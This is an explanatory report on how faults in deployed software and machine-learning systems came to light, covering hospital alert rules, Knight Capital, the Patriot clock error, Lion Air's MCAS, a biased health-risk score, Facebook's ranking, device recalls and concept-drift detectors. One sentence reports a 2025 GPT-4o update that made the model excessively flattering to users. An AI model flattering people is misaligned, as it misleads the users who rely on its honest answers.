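Four malfunctions in 8,300 alert-months is one for every 173 years that a rule is in use. At that rate, a hospital with 200 rules would have slightly more than one malfunction a year, or more than three if all nine unresolved cases were also malfunctions.

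Later studies suggest that these two hospitals were not unusual. *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions* (Wright, Ai and colleagues, 2018) found similar patterns across organisations and records systems, including trouble with changed codes and upgrades. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine failures in rules that depend on how a patient takes a drug, some producing false alerts and others missing necessary ones. Detection also looks feasible. *Unsupervised anomaly detection of implausible electronic health records* cites a comparison of six statistical methods on four hospital alert systems, in which every method found the known malfunctions. However, finding a confirmed fault in old data is easier than finding a new one live, and a method that flagged everything would also have found the known malfunctions.

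All these methods detect changes in a rule's behaviour. They cannot find a rule that has been wrong since its first day, because its faulty counts are the baseline. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* uses a broader definition of malfunction that includes inadequate logic and incorrect medical knowledge. The NEWS rule that treats a missing reading as normal would be a malfunction under this definition, but its control chart could show nothing unusual.

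### Rules that go out of date

In three of the five hospital failures that reduced or stopped alerts, nobody had changed the rule. A drug's code changed, a department closed, or a drug list got a new entry, and the rule gave the wrong answer because it relied on outdated information.

The expert systems of the 1980s had this problem on a much larger scale. Digital Equipment Corporation used one called XCON to turn customers' orders for computers into complete sets of compatible parts. New products kept making its rules obsolete. By 1987 XCON had about 6,200 rules. Soloway, Bachant and Jensen reported that year that roughly half of them changed annually, or about 60 a week. They considered XCON's performance satisfactory but said the system was becoming harder to change.

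That rate measures maintenance, so it gives only a rough idea of how fast the rules aged and does not show how long an outdated rule typically stayed in use. Some of XCON's mistakes were probably easy to notice, because a computer with a missing cable does not work once assembled. A missed thyroid test can be harder to notice, because the patient may seem fine for years.

### Ninety-seven e-mails before the market opened

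Alert rules advise a doctor, who can ignore them. When software acts directly, a fault can cause harm much faster, and official investigators then have a reason to reconstruct what happened.

Knight Capital was a stockbroker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 its software sent millions of unwanted orders in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, traces the fault back to years earlier.

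Knight's order router split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent these to exchanges. An old function called Power Peg kept count of the shares bought or sold and stopped when the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 its engineers moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg. If started after that, Power Peg would have kept sending orders even when the customer's order was complete, but nothing started it for seven years.

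In 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that was due to begin on 1 August. The engineers reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting, that had once switched on an old function called Power Peg, which they intended to delete. From 27 July they installed the new code on the router's eight servers in stages. A technician missed one server, and no one checked the work.

At 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, orders for early trading reached the router, and an internal system began sending e-mails to a group of staff. It sent 97 before the market opened at 9:30. Each named the router and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not set up these messages as alerts, and staff did not usually read them when they arrived.

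The fault had therefore shown up in e-mail 89 minutes before the harm began. Whether that could have justified an alarm depends partly on how many similar e-mails arrived on ordinary mornings. But the text mentioned a function that Knight had not used for nine years, which should have puzzled anyone who knew the system.

When the market opened, the eighth server handled 212 customer orders with the old function, Power Peg, and flooded the exchanges with orders. Senior staff realised very quickly that something was wrong, because they saw a huge position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. But the monitoring screen did not show the limit, and reaching it did not stop the orders. While looking for the cause, the staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which made them run Power Peg as well.

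A general check might have been more useful than someone reading the e-mails. The SEC notes that Knight had no control comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it. Since 212 orders went in and millions came out, such a comparison would not have needed statistics or knowledge of Power Peg.

Knight had also had a smaller warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks accidentally used test data to set prices after a weekend exercise and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm fixed that problem but did not check whether it could stop erroneous orders from other systems.

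### A clock error that grew by the hour

The Patriot is a US Army system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, a Patriot battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to engage an Iraqi Scud missile. The Scud hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the GAO, the US Congress's audit office, explains the fault.

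After the Patriot's radar detected a possible Scud, the computer predicted where the missile would be next and examined only that area, called the range gate. The prediction depended on the system's clock, which counted tenths of a second as whole numbers. The computer converted this count to seconds using only 24 binary digits. A tenth has no exact binary form, so each of the 36,000 ticks in an hour added an error of about a ten-millionth of a second.

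| Hours since start-up | Error in time (seconds) | Shift in range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The Patriot's error grew at a constant rate, but its consequences were not proportional to it. The officials responsible for the system said it could not track a Scud once the gate had shifted by 50%, which happened after about 20 hours. Someone who checked only whether the Patriot could still track its targets might have noticed little before then, but measuring the gate's position could have revealed the problem much earlier.

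Israeli forces had attached data recorders to the Patriots they controlled and found that the radar's range gate had shifted by 20% after eight hours. The US Army's project office received this finding on 11 February. American commanders had chosen not to use such recorders because they feared the equipment might shut the system down.

The Army confirmed the fault and released corrected software on 16 February. On 21 February it warned users that "very long run times" could shift the gate, but did not specify how long. Officials assumed that nobody would run a battery long enough for it to fail. They could have worked out the limit from the Israeli figures, since a shift of 20% in eight hours becomes 50% in 20 hours. They could also have told users to restart the system every few hours, which took 60 to 90 seconds and reset the error to zero.

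The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours when the Scud arrived, so it must have started up around the day of the warning or before. For the last 80 or so of those hours, it had been unable to track a Scud. The corrected software reached Dhahran the next day.

Conditions for catching this fault early were almost ideal. It grew at a constant rate, an independent measure revealed it while it was still small, and the people responsible knew about it two weeks before the deaths. But the warning did not include a number, and they could not deliver the fix fast enough.

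The Patriot was also used in conditions its rules were not written for. It was designed to operate in Europe against aircraft flying at up to about twice the speed of sound, and to move to a new position every few hours. In Saudi Arabia it stayed in one place for days and faced missiles that flew at five times the speed of sound.

### The flight before the crash

Lion Air flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX, crashed shortly after leaving Jakarta on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. The aircraft had shown the same fault the evening before, but that crew had landed safely.

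The fault involved MCAS, control software that pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air. Engineers had replaced the left sensor on 28 October because of earlier problems with the speed and altitude displays. The Jakarta Post (2018) reported that investigators had counted at least six malfunctions on the aircraft's flights since 26 October. FlightGlobal reported that the new sensor was misaligned. Its readings differed from the right sensor's by about 21°, and MCAS could not detect that they were wrong.

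*Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, describes an evening flight from Denpasar to Jakarta. Just after take-off the captain's control column began to shake, a warning that an aircraft is close to stalling, and it kept shaking for about 96 minutes. The nose also began to go down by itself. After the third time, the captain switched off the motor causing it. When he later switched it back on, the problem returned almost immediately, so he left it off for the rest of the flight.

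He had carried out a good test of where the fault was without knowing about MCAS, but the result did not reach the engineers in Jakarta, who worked from the maintenance log. In it he recorded three warnings about speed, altitude and control pressure, but left out the shaking column and the automatic nose-down movements. The motor's switches were back in their normal position after landing. The engineers cleaned part of the air-pressure system, tested it and released the aircraft. The procedures for the logged faults included no test of the sensor's readings.

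The captain also filed an electronic safety report, which did mention that the automatic trim was "running to the wrong direction". Lion Air's safety department acknowledged it at about 8:30 the next morning, two hours after Flight 610 had crashed. MCAS had pushed Flight 610's nose down more than 20 times in about six minutes. That flight's captain countered it each time until he handed control to the first officer, who did not counter it enough.

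Boeing's approved design for the 737 MAX included an alert on every aircraft for disagreement between the two sensors, which should have helped the engineers. Because of a software error, the alert worked only on aircraft with an optional display. Lion Air had not bought the display, and nothing indicated that the alert was not working. KNKT concludes that the previous crew would most likely have recorded the alert, and that the matching repair procedure would have found the bad sensor. Boeing had discovered the error after the aircraft entered service, decided that it was not a safety problem, and scheduled the fix for a later software update.

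The US House Transportation Committee (2020) found an even earlier sign. A Boeing test pilot in a flight simulator had taken more than 10 seconds to diagnose and respond to an unwanted activation of MCAS, and had called the condition "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume a response within four seconds. CBS News dates the result to 2012 and reports that it appeared in six internal Boeing documents, but that neither the aviation regulator nor the airlines heard about it.

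The table puts the three accidents on the same timeline. The Lion Air times are in Jakarta time.

| | Knight Capital | Patriot at Dhahran | Lion Air 610 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Onset | 2005, when engineers moved the counter | Before the war, in the original software | 2017, when the 737 MAX entered service |
| First trace in use | 1 August 2012, 8:01 a.m. | By 11 February 1991 | 28 October 2018, about 9:20 p.m. |
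| Recognition | Soon after 9:30 a.m. | 11–16 February | The same evening, but only by the crew and only in part |
| Serious harm | From 9:30 a.m. | 25 February | 29 October, about 6:30 a.m. |
| From first trace to harm | 89 minutes | At least 14 days | About 9 hours |

One could reasonably date the start of Knight's fault to the days after 27 July 2012 instead, when the technician missed a server, because the old function was not in use before then. That would shorten the wait for the first trace from seven years to less than a week, but it would not change the 89 minutes.

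In all three cases the fault left evidence in the working system before it did serious harm. This contradicts the simple expectation that edge cases cause harm without warning, although 89 minutes of warning helps only if someone at the firm is watching.

### Which failures get a report

These three accidents are well documented because they were disasters. If a Knight employee had read the e-mails at 8:05 and fixed the server, the SEC would probably not have issued an order, and this report could not cite the case as a fault found in time. Accident reports cover only failures that became large, so they provide little evidence of how often people catch such faults early.

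The reports contain a few of the missing cases. Israeli forces found the Patriot's clock error without a disaster of their own, but the finding appears in GAO's report only because of the deaths at Dhahran. Boeing had records of 30 flights between 2001 and 2018 on which the control column shook to warn of a stall. Twenty-one returned to the airport, three diverted elsewhere, and five, including the Lion Air flight from Denpasar, continued to their destinations. A collection of accident reports would include hardly any of these flights.

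Hindsight also distorts the evidence, because investigators who know the cause can search backwards for anything connected with it, and they usually find something. People at the time see the same clue among many that lead nowhere. The hospital studies are better evidence on this point, because the researchers examined every active alert, whether or not it had harmed anyone. They also had to deal with false leads, which in Oregon outnumbered the confirmed malfunctions by at least two to one.

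Accident reports also miss faults whose harm is spread across many separate cases. The lead-test alert did not fire for 850 days, and any child whose poisoning a doctor missed as a result would have looked like an isolated case. This may partly explain why people believe that rules fail visibly, since they rarely hear about the failures that are hard to see. Wright and colleagues searched for published accounts of failures like theirs and found two, both more than 20 years old.

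## How faults in working learned systems came to light

When an alert fails to appear, a doctor has nothing to notice. Failures in learned systems can be just as hard to detect, because each score or ranking can look reasonable on its own even when the results are wrong overall.

### A risk score that predicted spending

Some American hospitals give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. This is expensive, so they use software to find the patients who need it most. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one widely used software program at a large academic hospital. The software used a patient's insurance claims from one year to predict their medical costs in the next. The hospital automatically selected anyone whose predicted costs were above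 the 97th percentile for the extra help, and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

The program used cost as its proxy, and by that measure it treated Black and White patients alike. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost an average of $35,541 a year and White patients $34,059. Obermeyer and colleagues then compared the scores with an independent measure, patients' diagnoses and laboratory results. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients 3.8.

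The reason was that Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because they had more trouble getting care. An accurate prediction of cost therefore gave a sicker Black patient the same score as a healthier White one. The researchers simulated replacing White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off. In the simulation, the Black share of automatically selected patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

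This standing bias came from the choice of what to predict, and nothing in the study suggests that it grew over time. A control chart of the scores would have shown nothing unusual, as with the NEWS rule on missing readings. A hand-written formula that ranked patients by expected cost would probably have had the same fault.

The scores covered patients from 2013 to 2015 and the study appeared in October 2019, so the fault was in the hospital's data for almost four years or longer before the public heard of it. In Healthcare Innovation's *Why Are Biases Prevalent in Algorithms and What Can Be Done About It?* (2021), Obermeyer says the software screened 70 million people a year and "no one caught it", not the manufacturer, the hospitals, the doctors or the patients.

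The hospital had enough data to detect the fault. It held patients' diagnoses as well as their scores, and had roughly 500 yearly records of Black patients above the automatic cut-off. If the number of illnesses varies between patients with a standard deviation of 3 (an assumed figure), a difference of one illness would be about four standard errors from zero with 300 patients from each group. But somebody had to compare diagnoses with scores separately for each race. The program did not use race, and an average over all patients would have hidden the gap.

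Doctors were poorly placed to notice the bias, because they considered patients one at a time. Black patients made up 18.2% of the people in the programme, only slightly more than their share of the automatic selections, so the doctors' judgement seems to have corrected little of the bias. Outside evaluation had not revealed it either, because the Society of Actuaries had compared the ten most widely used programs, including this one, by how accurately they predicted cost, the same proxy the manufacturer used.

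A sceptical reviewer could have objected before the first patient got a score, because researchers had known for at least two decades that the American health system spends less on Black patients than on others with the same needs. As with written rules, people could have found this fault by reading the design, provided they knew about the spending gap, which the design left out.

The bias was fairly easy to reduce. Obermeyer and colleagues trained one new model to predict cost and another to predict how many chronic conditions would flare up. Black patients made up 14.1% of those in the top 3% of scores under the cost model and 26.7% under the illness model, but the group chosen by the illness model accounted for a smaller share of all costs (12.1%, compared with 16.5%). The team also worked with the manufacturer on a version that predicted health needs and reduced the bias by 84%. It is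 unclear when, or how widely, hospitals began using that version.

The insurer UnitedHealth Group owned the manufacturer. On 25 October 2019, New York regulators told the company to show that the program did not discriminate or to stop using it. Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019) reports that UnitedHealth answered that the model was highly predictive of cost, "which is what it was designed to do". The disagreement was about what the software was for. Judged by how well it predicted cost, it had no fault to detect, so the company's monitoring could have worked perfectly without ever raising an alarm.

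### A feed that rewarded outrage

Facebook's 2018 change to its News Feed comes closer to incentive-driven drift. The company began ranking posts to promote what it called "meaningful social interactions", especially between friends and family. In practice, posts that drew many comments and reactions reached more people. The Wall Street Journal (2021) used internal company documents to reconstruct what happened next, and its article later entered the record of a congressional hearing.

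One early sign came from outside the company later in 2018, when Jonah Peretti, head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to a senior Facebook official that the new ranking favoured divisive posts. Junk science and disturbing news were spreading while self-care articles and animal stories struggled, and Peretti's staff felt pressure to "make bad content", according to Newser's *Facebook Tweaked Its News Feed, Saw 'Unhealthy Side Effects'*. BuzzFeed depended on Facebook for readers, so it had its own reasons to dislike the change.

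According to Columbia Journalism Review, Facebook's researchers similarly found that publishers and political parties were turning to outrage and sensationalism, which earned more comments and reactions and therefore more reach. In a 2019 internal report, the researchers passed on complaints from parties in the European Union, Taiwan and India that Facebook's ranking had forced them to be more negative.

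Facebook introduced the flawed proxy on a particular day, through a deliberate update, but the drift came afterwards, as publishers learned what the ranking rewarded and produced more of it. This could have happened even if Facebook had never retrained the model. An engineer who replayed old posts through it might then have got the old scores and concluded that only the outside world had changed, when the incentive had partly caused that change. Concept drift and incentive-driven drift are therefore hard to separate when people can adapt to what a system rewards.

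Comments and reactions could not reveal the problem, since angry posts earned plenty of both. The content of the posts and testimony from the people who wrote them were more useful as independent measures. This evidence is weaker than laboratory results because it supports the claim that publishers changed their behaviour but does not show how much of the anger the ranking caused. Fox Business' *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history* reports that Facebook defended the change and attributed partisan divisions to a longer history.

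| | Health-risk program | Facebook's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Start of use | By 2013–2015 | 2018 |
| First known sign | Patient records from 2013–2015 | Publisher's complaint, 2018 |
| Recognition by the operator | None known before the outside study | By 2019 |
| Public recognition | October 2019 | 2021 |
| Correction | Revised version; date of use unclear | No clear date |
| Type of fault | Standing bias | Flawed proxy, then drift |
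| Independent measure | Diagnoses and laboratory results | Content of posts, publishers' accounts |

Facebook's staff recognised the drift within about a year of the change, and the public learned of it roughly two years later. According to the Journal, Mark Zuckerberg, the company's chief executive, resisted some of the proposed fixes because they might reduce engagement. The use of engagement as a proxy thus affected the correction as well as the fault, since any repair that worked was likely to lower engagement.

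Outside researchers with unusual access found the bias in the health program. At Facebook, a business partner complained and staff researchers investigated. Routine monitoring does not seem to have detected either fault first.

### Outages in a Google pipeline

Two famous cases cannot show what usually goes wrong. Google's reliability engineers have a longer record because they write a post-mortem, an account of causes and lessons, after a serious failure. In *How ML Breaks*, Papasian and Underwood (2020) reviewed the outages of one of the company's largest and oldest continuous machine-learning pipelines. Such a pipeline keeps reading new data, training models on it and sending the results to the servers that answer users.

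Most of the outages were not inherent to machine learning. McGlohon (2021), another Google engineer, gave figures from the review, which covered 15 years of post-mortems, in the talk *Demystifying ML in Production*. About 30% of the outages were inherent to machine learning, and about 40% were inherent to distributed systems, in which many computers have to work together. Papasian and Underwood made the two classifications separately, so the shares need not add up to 100%. McGlohon's examples of common causes include overloaded machines, unexpected interactions between systems and new software that nobody had tested properly.

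These figures support the suspicion that when a learned system gets worse, the cause is usually something other than its incentives. But they cannot be used to estimate how common incentive-driven drift is, because they come from post-mortems, which require an outage. A model that slowly learned to earn more clicks with worse recommendations would not cause an outage, and the company's metrics might even improve.

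McGlohon describes two ways such failures come to light. In a pipeline without safeguards, bad models reach users, predictions get worse, and people eventually lose trust in the product. In a better-run pipeline, a developer sees a decline on a quality dashboard and steps in before many users notice.

Developers often learn of a fault after others have noticed it. Underwood (2021), who founded Google's reliability team for machine learning, told other engineers that model quality is so hard to monitor that many incidents are "detected first in public". In *SRE for ML*, another talk that year, Underwood said it was still unsettled who should handle quality problems. Model developers understand what a model should do, but once a model is stable, its problems often come from the surrounding systems, which other engineers run. When it is unclear which team should fix a fault, the fault can last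 a long time even if both teams can see it. Practitioners writing in ACM Queue in 2025 still found it "sobering how little we actually understand" about running these systems well.

Underwood's remark is an expert's impression, with no count to support it. But it fits the survey of hospital software chiefs, most of whom had learned of alert-rule failures from users. Operators of learned and rule-based systems may therefore hear about many faults in the same way. For both, it matters whether the public can see the fault. Users noticed within days when a 2025 update made OpenAI's GPT-4o model excessively flattering, but a patient missed by a risk score cannot know that a nurse should have called.

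### Recalls of medical devices

Records of faults are more systematic for medical devices. In the United States, a manufacturer that removes or corrects a defective device generally has to report the recall to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA also lists the AI-enabled devices it has authorised, so researchers can match recalls to that list.

*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) covers 903 devices authorised up to August 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of them, or 4.8%. The median time from authorisation to recall was 458 days, and the middle half of the cases took between 263 and 1,092 days.

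The 458 days between authorisation and recall are longer than the detection delay. A fault can affect patients only once the device is in use, and the manufacturer must recognise the fault before recalling the device. If a later software update introduced the fault, the delay could be much shorter.

Ren and colleagues also looked for earlier signs of trouble in two public databases, one of problem reports sent to the FDA and one of manufacturers' safety notices from 18 European countries. They found nothing in either for 22 of the 43 recalled devices. The manufacturers may have discovered these faults themselves or heard about them privately, and some reports may have used a different name for the device. The analysis recorded only whether a report existed, so any report it found might have come after the recall.

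Many of the recalls probably had nothing to do with what a model had learned. Manufacturers recalled 12.1% of the devices that combined software with hardware but only 2.1% of software-only devices. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* lists recalls for short battery life, a faulty tilting mechanism, and scans that the software lost or sent to several patients. Most authorised devices use models that stay fixed after release, so they have little opportunity for incentive-driven drift.

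*Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* (Chen, Teng and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a comparison with ordinary software. It compares 162 recalls of AI-enabled devices with 9,639 recalls of software-related devices, most of which presumably ran hand-written code.

| Cause given for the recall | AI-enabled devices | Software-related devices |
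|---|---|---|
| Software design | 42% | 32% |
| Device design | 8% | 15% |
| Changes to software | 4% | 3% |
| Still under investigation | 23% | 6% |

The last row may mean that faults in AI-enabled devices are harder to trace, which would fit the view that people can understand written rules more easily. It may also just reflect that the recalls were more recent. None of the 42 causes in the full list refers to drift, training data or a badly chosen objective. If a model had drifted towards a flawed proxy, its manufacturer would probably have had to file the recall under software design.

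Chen and colleagues compare causes, not timing. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) reports when recalls happened. Of 950 AI-enabled devices, 60 had a total of 182 recall events. Of these events, 43.4% came within a year of clearance, about double the rate reported for all devices that reached the market by the same route. That route usually requires a manufacturer to show that a new device is similar to an existing one.

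More of the devices may have been faulty when they went on sale, so early recalls do not prove that people notice faults in learned systems sooner. Lee and colleagues suspect that the clearance process overlooks early failures, and devices without reported clinical validation had more recalls per device. Most AI-enabled devices are also fairly new, and a device that has been on the market for two years cannot yet have been recalled in its fifth year.

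If half of all faults led to a recall after one year and the other half after five, a study of three-year-old devices would find only the first half and report a typical delay of one year. The median of 458 days has the same weakness, because it includes only devices that manufacturers had recalled by August 2024.

Recalls also give some indication of how long faults take to correct once they are recognized. When Lee and colleagues finished collecting data in November 2024, 108 of the 182 recalls were still unresolved, 20 of them after more than three years.

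### Faults that never enter the records

All these records include only faults that somebody noticed. Incentive-driven drift is particularly likely to be missing because the numbers that operators watch may improve while the system drifts. According to Healthcare Innovation, Obermeyer's team found similar results in many other settings, both in health care and outside it. Faults like these would probably have stayed out of the records if nobody had looked for them.

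Ecologists have a similar problem when they count animals they cannot see, and one of their methods shows what better evidence would require. They catch some animals, mark and release them, and later catch a second group. Applied to faults, two teams would search the same systems independently:

estimated total = (faults found by team A × faults found by team B) ÷ faults found by both

If the operator's monitors found 20 faults, outside auditors found 15, and 5 were on both lists, the estimated total would be 60. The two teams together would have found 30 different faults, leaving about 30 undiscovered. The formula assumes that a fault found by one team is no more or less likely than any other fault to be found by the second. If both teams rely on the same proxy, they will tend to miss the same faults, and the estimate will be too low. A comparison between the health program's manufacturer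 and the Society of Actuaries would have had this problem, since both judged the program by cost.

Successful monitoring is also missing from the public cases, because an operator that catches drift early can retrain the model and tell nobody. Lee and colleagues could not count software updates that manufacturers did not label as recalls, and the public learned of Facebook's internal findings only through leaked documents. Outsiders appear often in the public cases partly because they publish what they find. The cases are therefore poor evidence that operators rarely catch drift, although they show that operators can miss a large fault for years.

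Delays are even harder to compare when the date a fault began is unknown. Facebook's change has a clear starting point because executives ordered it. The health program's fault was there from the first day of use, but the earliest patient records in the study give only the latest possible date for that day. A drift that builds up over many small updates may have no obvious first day. To date it, an operator would have to keep the old versions of the model and enough data from the time to measure what each one did.

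## Concept-drift detectors and what they miss

The standard tool for monitoring a model in use is a *drift detector*, a program that tracks the model's inputs, outputs or errors and raises an alarm when their statistics change. Researchers designed these detectors mainly for changes in the outside world, and the detectors respond very differently when the model's own incentives cause the change.

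### Changed inputs and changed answers

A model's environment can change in how often each kind of input occurs, P(X), or in how often each answer is correct for a given input, P(Y given X). If the invented hospital starts admitting more patients over 80, P(X) changes. If a new virus makes patients with normal vital signs collapse overnight, P(Y given X) changes, because normal readings no longer mean a patient is safe. *Time to Retrain?* (Pham, Premkumar et al., 2024) calls a change in inputs alone "data drift" and uses "concept drift" only for a change in the right answers.

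Detecting a change in the right answers usually requires *labels*, the correct answers for past cases. *A Survey on Semi-Supervised Learning for Delayed Partially Labelled Data Streams* (Gomes, Grzenda and colleagues, 2021) includes a table, adapted from Indrė Žliobaitė, of what a detector can find without labels.

| | Right answers change | Right answers stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs change | Important and observable | Observable |
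| Inputs stay the same | Important but unobservable | No drift |

The lower left cell shows a mathematical limit. If the distribution of the inputs doesn't change, neither does the distribution of anything calculated from them, including a fixed model's scores.

Even when the inputs do change, a monitor that checks only the inputs cannot distinguish a harmless change from a harmful one. *Expert-Driven Monitoring of Operational ML Models* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a web shop that predicts which customers will leave, using their age and recent page visits. If the shop advertises to young people, its customers get younger but the predictions remain sound. If a competitor does the same, the shop's young customers visit fewer pages and start leaving, and the predictions go wrong.

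### Following the error rate

The Drift Detection Method (DDM), which João Gama and colleagues published in 2004, uses labels. After i labelled decisions, it calculates the share p that were wrong and the standard error of that share:

s = √(p(1 − p) ÷ i)

It stores the values of p and s from the moment when p + s was lowest, called p_min and s_min. It gives a warning when p + s reaches p_min + 2s_min and raises an alarm at p_min + 3s_min.

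Suppose bad decisions make up exactly 2% of the hospital's first 10,000 labelled decisions, arriving at a steady rate, and exactly 3% after that. DDM's warning level is then 2.28% and its alarm level 2.42%, and it runs as follows.

| Labelled decisions | p | s | p + s | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.00% | 0.14% | 2.14% | Lowest so far |
| 11,000 | 2.09% | 0.14% | 2.23% | Nothing |
| 12,000 | 2.17% | 0.13% | 2.30% | Warning |
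| 14,200 | 2.30% | 0.13% | 2.42% | Alarm |

The alarm comes about 4,200 decisions after the change, or about four days at 1,000 a day. A longer record before the change would make DDM slower, because p is an average over the whole record. After 100,000 decisions at the old error rate, the same rise would take about 9,900 decisions to detect. ADWIN, a detector from 2007, avoids this by averaging over a window of recent results. When the older and newer parts of the window differ by more than chance would explain, it signals a change and drops the older part.

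Both methods need only a list of right and wrong answers, so they work equally well on written rules. But like CUSUM, they would miss a one-in-a-million flaw among ordinary mistakes.

Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?*, used artificial data and three kinds of model to test how well concept-drift detectors work when the right answers change gradually.

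| Model | Detector | Average delay (cases) | Drifts missed | Cases between false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | ADWIN | 518 | 40% | 9,728 |
| Naive Bayes | DDM | 2,689 | 70% | 238,456 |
| Decision tree | ADWIN | 603 | 20% | 6,846 |
| Decision tree | DDM | 711 | 40% | 1,408 |
| Self-adjusting tree | ADWIN | 405 | 30% | 4,365 |
| Self-adjusting tree | DDM | 358 | 80% | 23,130 |

DDM was quickest on the self-adjusting tree, but it missed 80% of the drifts there. A model that keeps adjusting to new data probably keeps its error rate from rising enough to trigger an alarm. In a larger comparison of ten detectors on 16 datasets, Iovine and colleagues found that detectors generally did worse on gradual changes than on abrupt ones, even though gradual changes give people more time to act.

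The error rate can also rise when the model has not got worse. Suppose it misjudges 10% of patients who deteriorate and 1% of those who do not. If a hard winter raises the share who deteriorate from 5% to 15%, the overall error rate rises from 1.45% to 2.35%, although the rate within each group is unchanged. In *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, Prati and de Faria (2026) note that such shifts can set off false alarms in DDM and ADWIN. They recommend tracking accuracy separately for each group, and in their tests a detector built this way raised no excess false alarms when only the mix of cases changed.

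### Waiting for the right answer

The four-day figure in the DDM example depends on the hospital learning immediately whether each decision was right. Many organisations wait much longer. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) gives the wait as 30 to 180 days for card fraud, where customers must first dispute a payment, and 12 to 36 months for loans. For software that predicts which code changes contain bugs, *Detecting Concept Drift for the reliability prediction of Software Defects* (2023) cites waits from one day to more than 11 years, with medians typically around 90 days or less.

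This wait adds to the detector's own delay. With labels 90 days late, DDM's alarm would sound around day 94, and a better detector could save at most four days. Gomes and colleagues show the effect in an experiment with three abrupt changes in a stream of 100,000 cases. When labels arrived immediately, ADWIN detected the changes almost at once. When labels arrived 10,000 cases late, the detections did too, and in the meantime the model's accuracy fell below the 50% that guessing would score.

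Late labels can also make retraining less effective. *When Does Oversampling Help?* (2026) divides the label delay by the time the change takes to complete. At a ratio of 2, the old relation between inputs and answers has disappeared before its labels arrive, so a model that retrains on them learns a relation that no longer holds. *Machine Learning (In) Security* (2020) reports this problem in a simulation of malware detection. Adding a drift detector greatly improved the detection rate when labels were immediate, but when they were late, models that used detectors such as ADWIN caught less malware than models without them.

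Some cases never get a label, and a model's output may determine which ones. A bank finds out whether the people it lent to repaid, but not whether the people it rejected would have. Prati and de Faria point out that an evaluation based only on the accepted cases can be biased. The invented hospital has the same problem, since nurses can acknowledge only the warnings that the model issues, and a patient it wrongly fails to flag gets no label.

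### Comparing the inputs instead

A detector that does without labels can start immediately. A common choice is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test, which compares two samples of a single quantity. For every value, it calculates the share of each sample at or below that value, and it then takes the largest gap between the two shares. With samples of N and M cases, and a 5% chance of a false alarm, the test raises an alarm when the gap exceeds about

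1.36 × √((N + M) ÷ (N × M))

Suppose the hospital compares the ages of 200 earlier patients with those of 200 recent ones.

| Age | Earlier patients at or below | Recent patients at or below | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 15% | 11% | 4 |
| 60 | 42% | 33% | 9 |
| 75 | 74% | 62% | 12 |
| 85 | 93% | 88% | 5 |

If the gap is no larger at any other age, the result is 12 points. The limit for samples of this size is 13.6, so the detector raises no alarm. With 1,000 patients in each sample, the limit would be 6.1 and the same gap would raise an alarm.

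Models often use hundreds of inputs, and a test that examines each one separately can miss changes in how they relate. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (Tan, Shih and colleagues, 2025), by a team at American Express, proposes comparing all the inputs together. The method splits the training data, a later reference sample and the new data into batches. It measures how far each training batch is from a reference batch and from a new batch, then tests whether the two distances differ on average.

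The published results come from simulations with 100 artificial inputs, not from American Express's own models. When only the correlations between inputs changed, KS tests run separately on each input missed at least 91% of the changes, while a version of the batch method based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence missed at most 5%. When every input's average shifted slightly, the KS tests missed nothing with about 88,000 cases per sample, but in a second experiment with 5,000 cases they missed 91% of the smallest shifts. No method was best for every kind of change, so a company would need some idea of which kinds to expect. Tan and colleagues accept that without labels they cannot detect a change that affects only the right answers.

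### Significant alarms that did not matter

Large samples make these tests extremely sensitive. In *A monitoring framework for deployed machine learning models with supply chain examples*, Eck, Kabakci-Zorlu and colleagues (2022) monitored three sales-forecasting models at IBM during March 2022. One dataset had about 332,000 product-and-shop combinations in each sample, so a gap of a third of a percentage point was enough to trigger an alarm. Another had 13.5 million, so a gap of a twentieth of a point was enough.

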